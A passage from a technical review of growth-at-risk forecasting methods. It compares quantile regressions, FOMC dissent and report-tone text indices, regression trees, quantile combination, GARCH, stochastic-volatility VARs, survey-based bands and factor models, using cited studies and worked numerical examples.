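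Adding the NFCI to current growth lowers the loss by 12% in the lower quantiles but raises it by 4% in the centre and 3% in the upper quantiles, so the average does not change. Adding the 123 series with ridge lowers the lower-quantile loss by another 9%. Ridge does better here than it did for Carriero and colleagues, who used 29 predictors and found that it did worse than a plain regression on growth and the NFCI.

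If the NFCI improves forecasts only in the lower quantiles, it seems to add information about the tail, because a better mean forecast should also improve forecasts of the central quantiles. But the estimated improvement is imprecise. When Ortiz and Rodrigo added the NFCI to the model with growth and the 123 series, the lower-quantile loss fell by 16%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.24.

The dissent index has almost the opposite pattern. Adding it to growth and the 123 series lowers the loss by 5.6% in the centre and 4.3% in the upper quantiles, but has no effect in the lower ones. When the model also includes the NFCI, the central gain rises to 8.3%, partly because the dissent index offsets the NFCI's harm to the central forecasts. The simple model with growth and dissent has a slightly lower central loss than the largest model.

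With the NFCI and the 123 series included, dissent also lowers the lower-quantile loss by 4.5% (one-sided p = 0.006). Almost all of this gain comes from the 20% and 25% quantiles, where the loss falls by 6% and 10%. At the 5% quantile the loss is 1.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the index adds little to forecasts of growth-at-risk as economists usually define it.

When dissent is high, growth tends to exceed what the public data imply, so Ortiz and Rodrigo interpret the index as a correction to the centre of the forecast, not a measure of uncertainty. A correct location shift should improve the tail forecasts too. If errors are normal with constant variance, a small shift lowers tick loss by the same percentage at every quantile. Error in estimating the slope could hide that gain in the lower tail. The index begins in 1994, so the first forecast relied on about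 50 observations. With that sample, the formula above implies that estimating one coefficient raises tick loss by about 4% at the 5% quantile and 1.5% at the median. Overlapping outcomes make both increases larger. Estimating a common dissent slope for all quantiles would test this explanation directly.

This study has unusually strong safeguards. Ortiz and Rodrigo recorded the measures, penalties and two main tests before making any forecasts. Both tests were significant after correcting for the number of measures tried, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.045. Replacing the 123 series with their real-time vintages left the central gain at 5.6%. Contrary to Ortiz and Rodrigo's prediction, the gains were no larger in seven periods of stress chosen in advance than in other quarters.

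Some of their other results are harder to square with the idea that disagreement predicts growth:

- Two other measures of disagreement drawn from the same minutes did not give the same result. One made the forecast worse, and most of the other's gain disappeared under a weaker penalty.
- The share of members who formally dissented made the forecast 3.3% worse.
- Disagreement measured from transcripts of what members actually said also made the forecast worse, over the 41 periods for which transcripts were available. The minutes index is a prediction of this transcript measure, yet it forecasts growth better.

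Ortiz and Rodrigo suggest that the committee's written record filters the discussion and keeps the informative disagreement. The result could also be due to chance, since 70 overlapping outcomes amount to about 20 independent ones. It also depends on leaving the index unpenalised. When they penalised it as heavily as the 123 series, the overall gain fell from 4.1% to 0.03%. They argue that a penalty designed for 123 series would shrink any single predictor's coefficient almost to zero, and the plain regressions, which have no penalty, show the same central gain.

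A forecaster in 2008 could have read the minutes but not computed the index, because Tsang and Yang published their model in 2025 and the FOMC releases the transcripts it uses only after five years. The real-time test uses old vintages of the economic data but does not retrain the language model on what was available at each date.

None of the models in the table is a mean forecast with an error band. The closest comparison uses the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. When the model already included this forecast and the 123 series, adding dissent lowered the central loss by 12.6%. In the lower quantiles, with the NFCI also included, the gain was 5.2% and no longer significant (one-sided p = 0.15). Half of that gain came from the forecast for the four quarters that began in early 2008. The evidence that dissent improves the lower tail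 weakens once the model includes a good central forecast.

### The tone of company reports

*Words Matter* uses 766,847 annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1994 to 2024. A finance-specific dictionary classifies words as positive or negative. Each company's tone growth is the yearly growth in its share of positive words minus the yearly growth in its share of negative words. The paper then weights companies by stock market value to build a weekly index.

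Mixed data sampling (MIDAS) quantile regression connects the weekly index to quarterly GDP. It makes the weights on past weeks follow a smooth curve with a few parameters, instead of averaging the weeks or estimating a separate coefficient for each one. The model forecasts the 5% quantile of growth one quarter ahead. Its average tick loss was 0.889, which is 31% lower than the 1.296 for the same type of model with the weekly NFCI (p = 0.077).

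This gain is much larger than any that Ortiz and Rodrigo found for a text signal, but the test was easier. The benchmark uses only the NFCI and omits current growth, and the tone index replaces the NFCI instead of being added to it. The tone index could therefore forecast better because it carries information about current growth that a standard growth-at-risk regression already contains. The forecasts also use an 80-quarter window and eight lags, the settings that performed best among those tried, so choosing them with hindsight may have inflated the gain.

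In recessions, the tone model's advantage over the NFCI model shrinks to 12% (an average loss of 13.0 against 14.7) and is not significant (p = 0.25). The paper lists the recessions of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, but its data start in 1994 and it uses a 20-year window, so only the 2020 recession can fall in the evaluation period. If that period covers about 40 quarters, two of them in recession, those two account for roughly 70% of the tone model's total loss but only about a fifth of its advantage. Most of the gain would then have come from forecasting calmer quarters or the rebound.

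In a plot of next-quarter growth against tone, the OLS line is almost flat while the 5% quantile line slopes upwards, so a worse tone goes with a lower tail but hardly any change in the mean. A mean forecast would miss this. But the plot shows in-sample fits with no other predictors, and the paper reports no out-of-sample scores for the centre of the distribution that could confirm the contrast.

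### Regression trees for quantiles

A linear quantile regression assumes that each one-unit rise in financial stress lowers the quantile by the same amount. A regression tree instead groups observations using yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress is above 0.4 and, if so, whether growth last quarter was below 1%. Each combination of answers leads to a different forecast. Trees can therefore represent thresholds and interactions, such as stress that matters only when the economy is already weak.

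Quantile random forests, one of the methods Adrian and colleagues tried, grow 2,000 trees on the data. A past quarter gets more weight the more often it ends up in the same final group as the current one, and the forecast is the quantile of the weighted past outcomes. No forecast can be lower than the worst growth rate in the sample, which is a drawback for estimating growth-at-risk.

Clark, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Growth at Risk Using a Multi-country Non-parametric Quantile Factor Model*, combine trees with a linear regression for 11 advanced economies. For country i and quantile τ, growth is

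yᵢₜ = ω·g(xᵢₜ) + (1 − ω)·β′xᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ

The function g is a sum of many small trees, x contains past growth and an index of financial stress, and the error ε has its τ-quantile at zero. The weight ω is estimated for each country and quantile. The regression is linear when ω is 0 and uses only trees when ω is 1. The prior favours shallow trees to limit overfitting. It gives each tree a 95% chance of splitting the data at the first level, with about a 24% chance of a further split for each branch at the next level and about 11% for each branch at the level after that.

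The other parts of the model borrow information across countries. The model pulls each country's linear coefficients towards a cross-country average, which helps when each country has few slumps. The factor f captures shocks that hit many countries in the same quarter. Its value is unpredictable, but its volatility persists, so a global shock this quarter makes large errors more likely next quarter. This volatility resembles the changing error band of a mean-based model.

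Clark and colleagues forecast growth from 1990 to 2020 and compared their forecasts with those from separate linear quantile regressions for each country, in the style of *Vulnerable Growth*. One quarter ahead, their models lowered the CRPS by about 20% across countries. The reduction was smaller (10–15%) when the score was weighted towards the left tail and larger (about 30%) when it was weighted towards the right.

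The estimated weights support a role for nonlinearity in the tails. For most countries, ω is close to 1 at the extreme quantiles, often higher at 5% than at 95%, and close to 0 in the centre. But models with only trees and models with only the linear part had similar scores, and estimating ω helped only somewhat. Both types of model included the common factor and shrinkage, so most of the gain over the benchmark probably came from those features rather than the trees. Including other countries' data directly also added little once the model pulled the coefficients towards a common average.

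The gains also varied by country. Spain, France, Italy and the UK followed the overall pattern, while forecasts for Austria and Sweden were often best with trees alone. For the other five countries, including the US, Clark and colleagues found the simple benchmark hard to beat.

### Different weights at each quantile

With hindsight, a forecaster could have combined two models in the table of FOMC results, taking the lower quantiles from the largest model and the rest from the regression on growth and dissent. The average loss would have been 0.571, about 2% below that of the best single model. Quantile combination aims to use past forecasts to decide how much to rely on each model at each quantile.

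The simplest way to combine models is to average their forecasts of the same quantile. If two models have normal forecasts with means of 2 and −1 and a standard deviation of 2, their 5% quantiles are −1.3 and −4.3, which average −2.8. Averaging the two densities gives a lower 5% quantile, about −3.6, because the combined density is wider when the models disagree about the mean. Averaging quantiles ignores the risk implied by that disagreement, while averaging densities may exaggerate risk if both models are already well calibrated.

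With weights that vary by quantile and over time, the combined forecast from J models is

Qₜ(τ) = θ₀ₜ(τ) + Σⱼ θⱼₜ(τ)·qⱼₜ(τ)

where qⱼ is model j's forecast of the same quantile. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, let each weight drift as a random walk. The weights need not add up to one, and they can be negative, so the combination can subtract one model's habitual error from another's forecast. The constant θ₀ corrects a shared bias. Their settings make old data fade quickly, with an effective memory of roughly seven quarters. At the 5% quantile, a correct model would expect one breach every 20 quarters, so such weights must react to very little evidence about the tail.

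Kobayashi and colleagues estimate the weights for 18 countries together to get more evidence, with up to five common factors driving the weights. They combine the tree model of Clark and colleagues with three linear quantile regressions whose coefficients change over time. All four models use inflation, share prices, exchange rates and interest rates instead of a financial conditions index. The table gives the CRPS relative to that of the tree model from 2010 to the third quarter of 2023, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

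| Method | 18 countries, one quarter | 18 countries, one year | US, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination, countries linked | 0.925 | 0.757 | 0.999 |
| Combination, each country separate | 1.030 | 0.897 | 1.156 |
| Best single linear model | 1.034 | 0.796 | 1.205 |

Much of the combination's success comes from linking the countries. Without the link, the combination was worse than the tree model one quarter ahead, and its relative performance worsened sharply in 2020. One year ahead, a single linear model was 20% better than the tree model, and the linked combination was only about 5% better than the linear model. Kobayashi and colleagues report a similar pattern when the score gives more weight to either tail.

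For US growth one quarter ahead, the linked combination was only 0.1% better than the tree model, so the added complexity brought almost no improvement on average. It did avoid the 16% increase in US loss that came from combining the models separately. The correction is visible in the US weights at the 10% quantile. During the 2000s and most of the 2010s, one linear model had a clearly positive weight and a very similar one had a clearly negative weight.

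The comparison has no mean-based benchmark, and the timing of the predictors may make all the models look more accurate than they are. The equations for GDP use inflation, share prices and interest rates from the same quarter as the growth being forecast. If the tests used the equations as written, the forecasts relied on information that nobody had a quarter earlier.

### Can quantiles improve the mean forecast?

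Quantile forecasts also contain a mean forecast, because the mean is the average of all the quantiles:

E(Y|x) = ∫₀¹ Q(τ|x) dτ

If a predictor lowers every quantile below the 20th percentile by 2 points and leaves the others unchanged, the mean falls by 0.4 points. Even a predictor that affects only the tail therefore helps to forecast the mean. But when the quantiles are linear in the predictors, the OLS slope is the average of all the quantile slopes, so OLS already captures that effect. Forecasting the mean from the quantiles can help only if it estimates the mean more precisely, or if the relationship is nonlinear in a way that OLS misses.

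When growth has extreme outliers or a changing spread, other estimates of its centre can be more precise than the equally weighted mean. With normal errors, using the median instead of the mean raises the estimation variance by 57%, but with very fat-tailed errors (a Student's t with three degrees of freedom) it lowers the variance by 38%. A forecaster who knows how the spread changes can also give noisy quarters less weight. If the standard deviation is 2 in half the quarters and 3 in the other half, optimal weighting cuts the estimation variance by about 15% compared with equal weights.

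These reductions apply only to the error from estimating coefficients, which is usually a small part of the total. With three coefficients and 150 quarters, estimation adds about 2% to the mean squared error of an OLS forecast, so removing 38% of that error would improve the forecast by less than 1%. With 20 coefficients, the same proportional reduction would improve it by around 5%, so quantile methods have more room to improve the mean forecast in regressions with many predictors. The median is also a biased substitute for the mean if growth is skewed, and averaging over all the quantiles brings back the poorly estimated tails.

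The central gains that Ortiz and Rodrigo found came instead from adding a predictor to models that were already quantile regressions. The signal also appears in an ordinary correlation. From 1994 to 2025, the dissent index had a correlation of 0.38 with the error of the professional consensus, so a least-squares line would explain about 14% of its variance in sample.

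## Mean forecasts with a changing error band

Mean-based benchmarks differ mainly in how they set the error band. The simplest band is based directly on past errors. More elaborate bands widen after large surprises, or their width follows its own random process.

### A band taken from past errors

The simplest benchmark adds a quantile of past forecast errors to the current mean forecast ŷ:

Q(τ) = ŷ + q_τ(e), where e = growth − forecast

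If growth was more than 3 points below forecast in 5% of past quarters, and the current forecast is 2%, the 5% quantile is −1%. The band changes only slowly, as new errors enter the record and old ones drop out.

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, used this method for annual growth, starting from the forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes twice a year. They ignore the sign of the errors, so the 5% quantile is

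Q(0.05) = ŷ − q₀.₉(|e|)

If errors are symmetric, half of the largest 10% in absolute size are overpredictions. Out of 20 past errors, two lie beyond the 90% quantile of the absolute errors, but only one lies below the 5% quantile of the signed errors. The estimate based on absolute errors therefore depends less on a single bad year, but it is biased if most large errors are overpredictions. If eight out of ten are, growth will fall below the supposed 5% quantile 8% of the time.

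Extreme data have little effect on a band built from error quantiles. A band built from squared errors widens enormously after a year like 2020, but in a quantile the pandemic counts as one large error, regardless of its size. Becker and colleagues report coverage close to the stated level, and their bands score at least as well as those of more complex time series models. Their score combines the tick losses at both ends of the band, so it does not measure the lower tail separately.

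Central banks use similar methods. The Federal Reserve bases its published bands on the root mean squared error of past forecasts, while the Bank of England adds skewness to its fan charts based on its policymakers' judgment.

### How much wider the band must become

In the 2020 paper by Carriero and colleagues, the example with a symmetric distribution had a fall in the mean and a rise in the spread, so the lower quantile dropped sharply while the upper one barely moved. The 5% and 95% quantiles of a normal distribution are μ ± 1.645σ, so the upper one stays fixed when σ rises by the fall in μ divided by 1.645.

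Suppose the mean falls by m. The upper quantile stays where it was if σ rises by m/1.645. The lower quantile then falls by m because of the mean and by another m because of the spread, or 2m in total. If the mean falls by 1.5 points, the standard deviation must rise by 0.91, and the 5% quantile falls by 3 points:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.5 | 2.00 | −0.8 | 5.8 |
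| After | 1.0 | 2.91 | −3.8 | 5.8 |
| After, with the old band | 1.0 | 2.00 | −2.3 | 4.3 |

A forecaster who kept the old error band would miss half of the fall in the lower tail and wrongly predict a fall in the upper tail.

### GARCH and the size of the last surprise

GARCH makes the band respond to surprises. The usual version for growth, the AR(1)-GARCH(1,1), has one equation for the mean and one for the variance:

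yₜ₊₁ = c + φyₜ + εₜ₊₁, with εₜ₊₁ = σₜ₊₁zₜ₊₁

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + αεₜ² + βσₜ²

Here z is a random error with mean zero and variance one. The 5% quantile for next quarter is c + φyₜ + σₜ₊₁·q(0.05), where q(0.05) is either −1.645 or the 5% quantile of the model's past errors, each divided by its σ. For growth over a year, the forecaster simulates thousands of four-quarter paths, averages growth over each path, and takes the 5% quantile of those averages.

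With c = 1.75, φ = 0.3, ω = 0.4, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, mean growth in normal times is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 2, as in the first row of the table. If growth then comes in at −3.5, six points below forecast, the next mean forecast drops to 0.7 and the variance rises to 0.4 + 0.2 × 36 + 0.7 × 4 = 10.4, which is a standard deviation of 3.2. The 5% quantile falls from −0.8 to −4.6, while the 95% quantile rises only from 5.8 to 6.0. The model uses no financial data and has no skewness, yet it produces a steep fall in growth-at-risk with a stable upper tail.

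The example also shows two weaknesses of the model. The band widens only after the first bad quarter, so the model gives no early warning of a sudden slump. The band also widens just as much after a positive surprise of the same size. If growth had come in six points above forecast, the 95% quantile would have jumped to 9.6 and the 5% quantile would have stayed near −1. Over a long sample, this model makes the lower tail more volatile than the upper one only if large negative surprises outnumber large positive ones.

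### GARCH against quantile regression in 24 countries

Brownlees and Souza tested whether quantile regressions on financial and other risk indicators could beat this simple model out of sample. Their data, which *Cross sectional dependence in growth at risk* reuses, cover 24 OECD countries from 1973 to 2016 and include seven predictors, among them the IMF's index of national financial conditions, the gap between long and short interest rates, house prices, and global measures such as an index of geopolitical risk. The forecasts start one quarter ahead and do not cover the current quarter.

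One of their checks was a dynamic quantile test, which Carriero and colleagues later adapted. It records a one when growth falls below the forecast quantile (a breach) and a zero otherwise, then regresses this series on its own past values. If the forecasts are right, one breach should not help predict the next, at least for forecasts made one quarter ahead. A model that reacts too slowly to a recession fails the test because its breaches come in runs.

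Brownlees and Souza found that the two approaches performed similarly and that GARCH was, if anything, more accurate. Schick (2024), in *Real-time Nowcasting Growth-at-Risk using the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, adds that the GARCH density forecasts were also more accurate. Brownlees and Souza estimated the error distribution from the data instead of assuming it was normal, and found moderately fat tails and no significant skew.

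Their explanation is that GARCH does not require the forecaster to know what will cause the next slump. A quantile regression needs a predictor that keeps working, and a credit indicator that predicted one recession may miss the next. GARCH tracks only the size of recent errors, whatever caused them, so it can forecast well even when it describes the economy poorly. It also uses every quarter, not just the few in the tail, to estimate its 5% quantile.

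The design has several weaknesses, which do not all favour the same method. The most serious is that many countries lack complete national financial data. *Why is Growth at Risk?*, a master's thesis by Bini and Mueck (2021) that Brownlees supervised, used the same data for 17 European countries and the United States. The IMF publishes no financial conditions index for ten of these 18 countries, so Brownlees and Souza substituted the average of the countries that have one. They partly filled four more series in the same way, leaving only France, Germany, the UK and the US with complete national data. A global average cannot register a banking crisis in one small country, so the results may understate what quantile regressions can predict from national financial conditions. The problem may be smaller in later years, since the available national series moved closely together after the launch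 of the euro.

According to Schick, the study also used the final version of the financial conditions index, which forecasters did not have at the time. This second weakness should have helped the quantile regressions, but GARCH still did at least as well.

The comparison also changes the method and the predictors together, so the problem may be the regression and not the financial data. Bini and Mueck therefore condensed the financial series and growth rates of all their countries into common factors and combined these with GARCH errors. They concluded that financial conditions do have predictive power, especially in times of extreme financial stress. *Cross sectional dependence in growth at risk*, however, found that models with vulnerability indicators ranked low. Both studies reuse the original data, including the substituted series, so neither is an independent check.

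*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) draws a related distinction for the G7, between whether financial predictors improve accuracy and whether a forecast without them is detectably misspecified. A method that shrinks or drops predictors may discard some that carry information about the tail.

The GARCH result is also compatible with a good deal of predictability beyond the mean. A GARCH band changes width every quarter, so its success does not support using a constant band. The result does cast doubt on the claim that financial indicators predict the lower tail better than the recent behaviour of growth does.

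### Vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility

The vector autoregression (VAR) of Carriero and colleagues forecasts GDP growth, the unemployment rate, inflation, the federal funds rate and the NFCI together, each from four past values of all five:

yₜ = Π₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Π₄yₜ₋₄ + vₜ, with vₜ = A⁻¹Λₜ^½εₜ

ln λᵢₜ = γ₀ᵢ + γ₁ᵢ ln λᵢₜ₋₁ + νᵢₜ

Here y contains the five variables, ε contains independent normal shocks, and the matrix A lets a shock to one variable affect the others in the same quarter. Λₜ contains the variances λᵢₜ. Volatility is stochastic, as in Manzan's benchmark, which means that the variances have their own random shocks, ν, whereas in GARCH past errors completely determine the variance.

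Bayesian estimation with a Minnesota prior gives many plausible sets of coefficients and volatilities instead of one. The forecaster draws one set, simulates future growth from it, and repeats this to get 5,000 simulated outcomes. The 5% quantile is roughly the 250th lowest outcome.

In this model the NFCI can lower mean growth, but its level has no direct effect on the variance of growth. A second version adds that link through a common factor shared by all five variances. The factor depends on last quarter's economic and financial data and also enters the equations for the means. A rise in uncertainty can then lower mean growth and widen the error band at the same time, which allows the forecast distribution to be skewed.

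The estimates suggest that growth errors have an unusual shape mostly because their spread changes. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, equals 3 for a normal distribution. The VAR's in-sample errors in forecasting growth had a kurtosis of 6.5, which fell to 3.0 after Carriero and colleagues divided each error by its estimated standard deviation. Neither the slight positive skewness of the rescaled errors (0.13) nor the negative skewness of GDP growth itself (−0.36) was significantly different from zero. These tests pool all quarters, so they could miss skewness that appears only in a few recessions.

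Carriero and colleagues then compared both versions with a quantile regression on growth and the NFCI, for forecasts made from 1985 to 2018. They used real-time vintages of GDP, prices and unemployment, but the revised NFCI. Each value below is a VAR's loss divided by the quantile regression's loss, so a value under 1 means the VAR did better.

| Measure | One quarter: basic VAR | One quarter: with common factor | One year: basic VAR | One year: with common factor |
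|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick loss, 5% quantile | 1.099 | 0.978 | 0.877 | 0.899 |
| Score weighted towards the left tail | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.909 | 0.923 |
| Root mean squared error of the median | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.885 |

None of the differences in the first two rows is significant. At one year, the VARs' advantage is partly due to the recession of 1990–91, around which the quantile regression forecast badly. At one quarter, the basic VAR's median forecast was about 12% more accurate than the quantile regression's, but its 5% quantile was about 10% less accurate. The VAR's band was too wide, as growth fell below its 5% quantile in only two of 134 quarters, compared with six for the quantile regression. A joint score for the quantile and the expected shortfall at one quarter also favoured the quantile regression over the basic VAR, and the difference was significant at the 10% level.

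Carriero and colleagues conclude that quantile regression offers no advantage in accuracy, which is a fair reading of these numbers. But with so few tail observations, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method. The VAR had three more predictors, although a version with only growth and the NFCI gave similar results. The comparison included no VAR with constant variance, so it cannot show how much the changing error band contributed.

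The VARs were much less sensitive than the quantile regression to the choice of financial indicator. Carriero and colleagues replaced the NFCI with "turbulence", a measure of how unusual recent share price movements at large financial companies are. The quantile regression then produced expected shortfalls below −30% one quarter ahead and of about −40% one year ahead, while the VAR's forecasts hardly changed. For forecasts from 1972 to 2011, the basic VAR's tick loss at one quarter was 34% lower than the quantile regression's, a significant difference. The quantile regression did badly because it was poorly estimated, so this result is little evidence about whether turbulence contains information about the tail.

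Financial conditions still mattered in the VAR, mainly for the timing of the largest tail movements. When Carriero and colleagues re-estimated the model in sample without them, the lower tail remained more volatile than the upper one, but the largest movements came at considerably different dates.

The asymmetry that all these models are meant to explain was much weaker out of sample. Carriero and colleagues compared the volatility of the expected shortfall with that of its mirror image, average growth above the 95% quantile. In sample, the one-year-ahead shortfall was 1.5 times as volatile as its mirror image in the quantile regression and 1.9 times as volatile in the basic VAR. Out of sample, the ratios were 1.2 and 0.9. One quarter ahead, the out-of-sample ratio for the quantile regression was 0.8, so the upper tail moved more than the lower one.

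### Bands around professional forecasts

The mean forecast can come from a survey instead of a model. About 40 forecasters take part in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), and their median forecast for the current quarter often beats standard time series models, though its accuracy falls quickly beyond one quarter ahead. The survey also asks participants for probabilities of different growth rates. Schick argues against using these because the questions are about calendar years, participants round their answers and tend to be overconfident, and bands built from past errors have proved more reliable.

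Past errors around the SPF are not equally large in all periods, so a constant band wastes information. Adams, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2021) let financial conditions move the error distribution. In simplified form, with s for the survey forecast and F for financial conditions, their quantile of growth is

Q(τ) = s + a(τ) + b(τ)·F

where a(τ) and b(τ) come from a quantile regression of the survey's errors on F. Suppose the survey forecast is 2, a(0.05) is −3 and b(0.05) is −1.5. The 5% quantile is −1 in average conditions and −2.5 when F is 1, even though no forecaster has changed the central forecast.

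This design removes whatever forecasters learned about the mean from financial conditions, because s already includes it. Schick reports that the financial variables significantly improved the out-of-sample forecasts compared with bands based only on past errors. This is some of the better evidence for predictability beyond a mean forecast, but part of the improvement could be a correction to the mean. If forecasters underreact to financial stress, their errors will be negative on average when F is high, and b(τ) will be negative at every quantile.

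The New York Fed now uses this research to publish monthly probability forecasts of US growth, inflation and unemployment, according to Becker and colleagues. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the forecasts because the underlying survey data are proprietary. Becker and colleagues deliberately use only public data for their own G7 bands and post each forecast with a time stamp.

Schick took the SPF median and added it to the mean equation of an autoregressive GARCH model, which leaves the width of the band to depend on past surprises:

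yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + γsₜ + σₜzₜ

The 5% quantile is the new mean plus σₜ·q(0.05), as before. Schick forecast growth in the current quarter, using real-time GDP data and the NFCI vintages that Amburgey and McCracken rebuilt. The model's forecasts of the lower quantiles were significantly better than those from quantile regressions with the NFCI. Once the survey for the quarter had come out, the NFCI added little.

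The survey median also improved forecasts of the upper quantiles, as a better mean forecast should. Allowing for skewness and fat tails brought no further gain at such a short horizon, though Schick cautions that this does not prove the true distribution is symmetric.

The two survey studies use different benchmarks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about financial conditions. Adams and co-authors compared a band that moves with financial conditions with one based only on past errors. Schick's benchmark band already widens after large surprises, which often come when financial conditions are tight. The NFCI may therefore predict the spread of growth but add little to a model that already tracks that spread in another way.

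### Tests on many monthly series

*Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* (Surprenant, 2025), a Bank of Canada working paper, came closer to a like-for-like comparison. It covers 112 monthly US series, including labour market data, interest rates and exchange rates, but not quarterly GDP. Each model pairs one series with the NFCI and uses a single lag, so all the models have the same predictors.

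A quantile VAR estimates its equations at 100 quantiles. To simulate next month, the forecaster draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each variable and uses the coefficients for the nearest quantile. A draw of 0.05, for example, selects the equation for the 5% quantile. Repeating this month by month gives one possible future, and thousands of such futures give the forecast distribution. Surprenant shows that the model's mean forecasts are linear in the predictors, like those of an ordinary VAR. Any large difference in accuracy between the two models should therefore come from the spread or shape of the forecast distribution.

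Surprenant compared the quantile VAR with a VAR with constant-variance normal errors, one with GARCH errors and one with stochastic volatility. The tests covered horizons of one to 12 months, over 510 months from 1980 to 2022 that include six recessions. The quantile VAR forecast the tails significantly better than the constant-variance VAR for nearly half of the series, often with a score 10% to 30% lower. It beat the other two VARs less often, mostly for labour market series, interest rates and exchange rates. It was almost never significantly worse than any of the three, and recessions did not account for its success.

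These results are more favourable to quantile methods than those for GDP. Monthly data give the quantile regressions more observations, up to 400 in each estimation window. The gains over the constant-variance VAR are good evidence that something besides the mean is predictable for many US series. The gains over the GARCH and stochastic volatility models are harder to interpret. In standard versions of those models, the NFCI does not affect the variance directly, so the quantile VAR may have forecast better because it let financial conditions widen the band, without any change in the shape of the distribution. The quantile VAR also failed some tests. Outcomes beyond its 5% and 95% quantiles tended to cluster, which should not happen if the model is correct.

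A Federal Reserve Board paper from March 2026 builds the link between mean and spread into a larger model. Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, explain 116 monthly US series from 1973 to 2023 with a few common factors. Leaving out some lags, the model is

Xₜ = BFₜ + vₜ

Fₜ = c + βFₜ₋₁ + bhₜ₋₁ + Hₜ^½eₜ

hₜ₊₁ = α + θhₜ + dFₜ₋₁ + S^½ηₜ

X contains the observed series, F the factors, and B the loadings that link the two. The vector h holds the logs of the factors' variances, and Hₜ holds the variances themselves. High volatility can lower or raise the factors in later months through b, and the factors can change volatility through d. The shocks e and η are also correlated, so a bad month for a factor can raise the variance in later months. These links skew simulated growth over several months, even though every shock is normal. The 5% quantile is again the fifth percentile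 of the simulated outcomes.

The tail behaviour of a series depends on its factor loadings. Suppose a financial stress factor becomes more volatile when it rises. A series with a negative loading on it, such as the production of construction materials, falls and becomes more volatile at the same time, so its lower tail moves most. A series with a positive loading, such as a credit spread, has a volatile upper tail. Food consumption and electricity have small loadings and fairly stable tails. Caldara and colleagues found that this pattern remained when they switched off the shocks specific to each series, but disappeared when they shuffled the loadings at random.

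The factor model forecast the tails of real activity and inflation better than quantile regressions did, both in sample and out of sample. Quantile regressions that used financial conditions directly did better for financial variables. Surprenant also found that quantile methods did better for interest rates and exchange rates, but the two papers' results conflict on real activity, at least for the labour market. This may be because Surprenant gave every model the same two variables, while the factor model uses all 116 series. Some of the factor model's advantage in the tails of real activity may come from a better forecast of the mean.

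## Whether anything other than the mean is predictable

Surprenant's tests suggest that something besides the mean is predictable for many monthly US series. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, however, studied GDP growth in 13 advanced economies and found that movements in the mean can be estimated with some precision, but that estimates of changes in spread and skewness are too uncertain to use. They also found that financial data add little once a forecaster knows the state of the economy.

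### A global factor and a financial factor

The NFCI partly reflects the weakness of the economy itself. To separate this shared movement from purely financial information, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues estimated two factors from more than 100 monthly US series in the FRED-MD database. Leaving out lags, each series z is

zᵢₜ = λᵢgₜ + δᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ, with δᵢ = 0 for series that are not financial

The global factor g affects every series, including output, jobs, prices, interest rates and share prices. The financial factor f affects only the financial series and is uncorrelated with g by construction. If share prices fall while firms cut jobs, the global factor captures most of the fall in share prices. The financial factor captures changes such as a widening of credit spreads that has no counterpart in the rest of the economy.

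They then forecast growth over the next one and four quarters with three sets of predictors:

1. Current growth.
2. Current growth and the global factor.
3. Current growth, the global factor and the financial factor.

Comparing the second model with the third shows what purely financial information adds. All three use the method of *Vulnerable Growth*, which runs quantile regressions and then fits a skewed t-distribution. The first estimates used data from 1975 to early 1984, and the sample then grew one quarter at a time until the third quarter of 2019.

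### Three decades of forecasts

One quarter ahead, both models with the global factor lowered their mean forecasts sharply in the Great Recession, and adding the financial factor made little difference. The forecast variance did not rise until a few quarters after the recession began, and then not by much compared with its level in the 1990s. Skewness and kurtosis changed over the sample, but Plagborg-Møller and colleagues could not relate the changes to recessions. The four-quarter-ahead forecasts reacted even later.

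None of the models predicted the start of the recession, and all of them gave a low probability to the growth rate of early 2008. The two models with the global factor forecast a wider range of outcomes after financial stress jumped in the last quarter of 2008, when the recession was already a year old.

The second and third models had almost the same average score at one quarter, and the third scored very slightly higher at four quarters. But the score was a poor choice for judging tails. It is the forecast density at the actual growth rate, without the logarithm, and averaging it rewards overconfidence. Suppose growth is normal with a standard deviation of 2. A forecaster who knows this gets an average score of 0.141, while one who wrongly halves the standard deviation gets 0.178. The score also gives almost no weight to slumps, because the density there is close to zero under any forecast.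 If growth is −6, a normal forecast with mean −1 has a density of 0.009 with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.033 with a standard deviation of 3. The wider forecast's density is nearly four times as high, but this adds less than 0.0002 to an average over 140 quarters.

Estimation noise also puts the financial factor at a disadvantage. The first quantile regressions had about 35 observations, fewer than two of them in the 5% tail. By the large-sample formula given earlier for tick loss, one extra coefficient raises the loss at the 5% quantile by about 6% with 36 observations, and by 2.5% on average as the sample is extended to 2019. The financial factor would have to improve the true tail forecast by that much to offset the added loss.

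The financial factor looks more useful in sample. In the online appendix to their paper, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) report least-squares regressions of growth on the same predictors. Adding the factor raises the share of variance explained from 34% to 40% at one quarter, and from 18% to 40% at four quarters. Because these regressions estimate the mean, they suggest that financial conditions contain information about average growth over the coming year, though the factor helped little out of sample.

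### Nowcasts from 2005 and the pandemic

Financial data might still help because they arrive early. A month's share prices and interest rates are available the day after it ends, employment figures after about five days, industrial production after 16 and consumer spending after 30. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues therefore tested nowcasts from 2005 to 2019, using real-time vintages and re-estimating the factors at every data release. They compared the global factor alone, the global and financial factors together, and a third factor extracted only from nonfinancial series.

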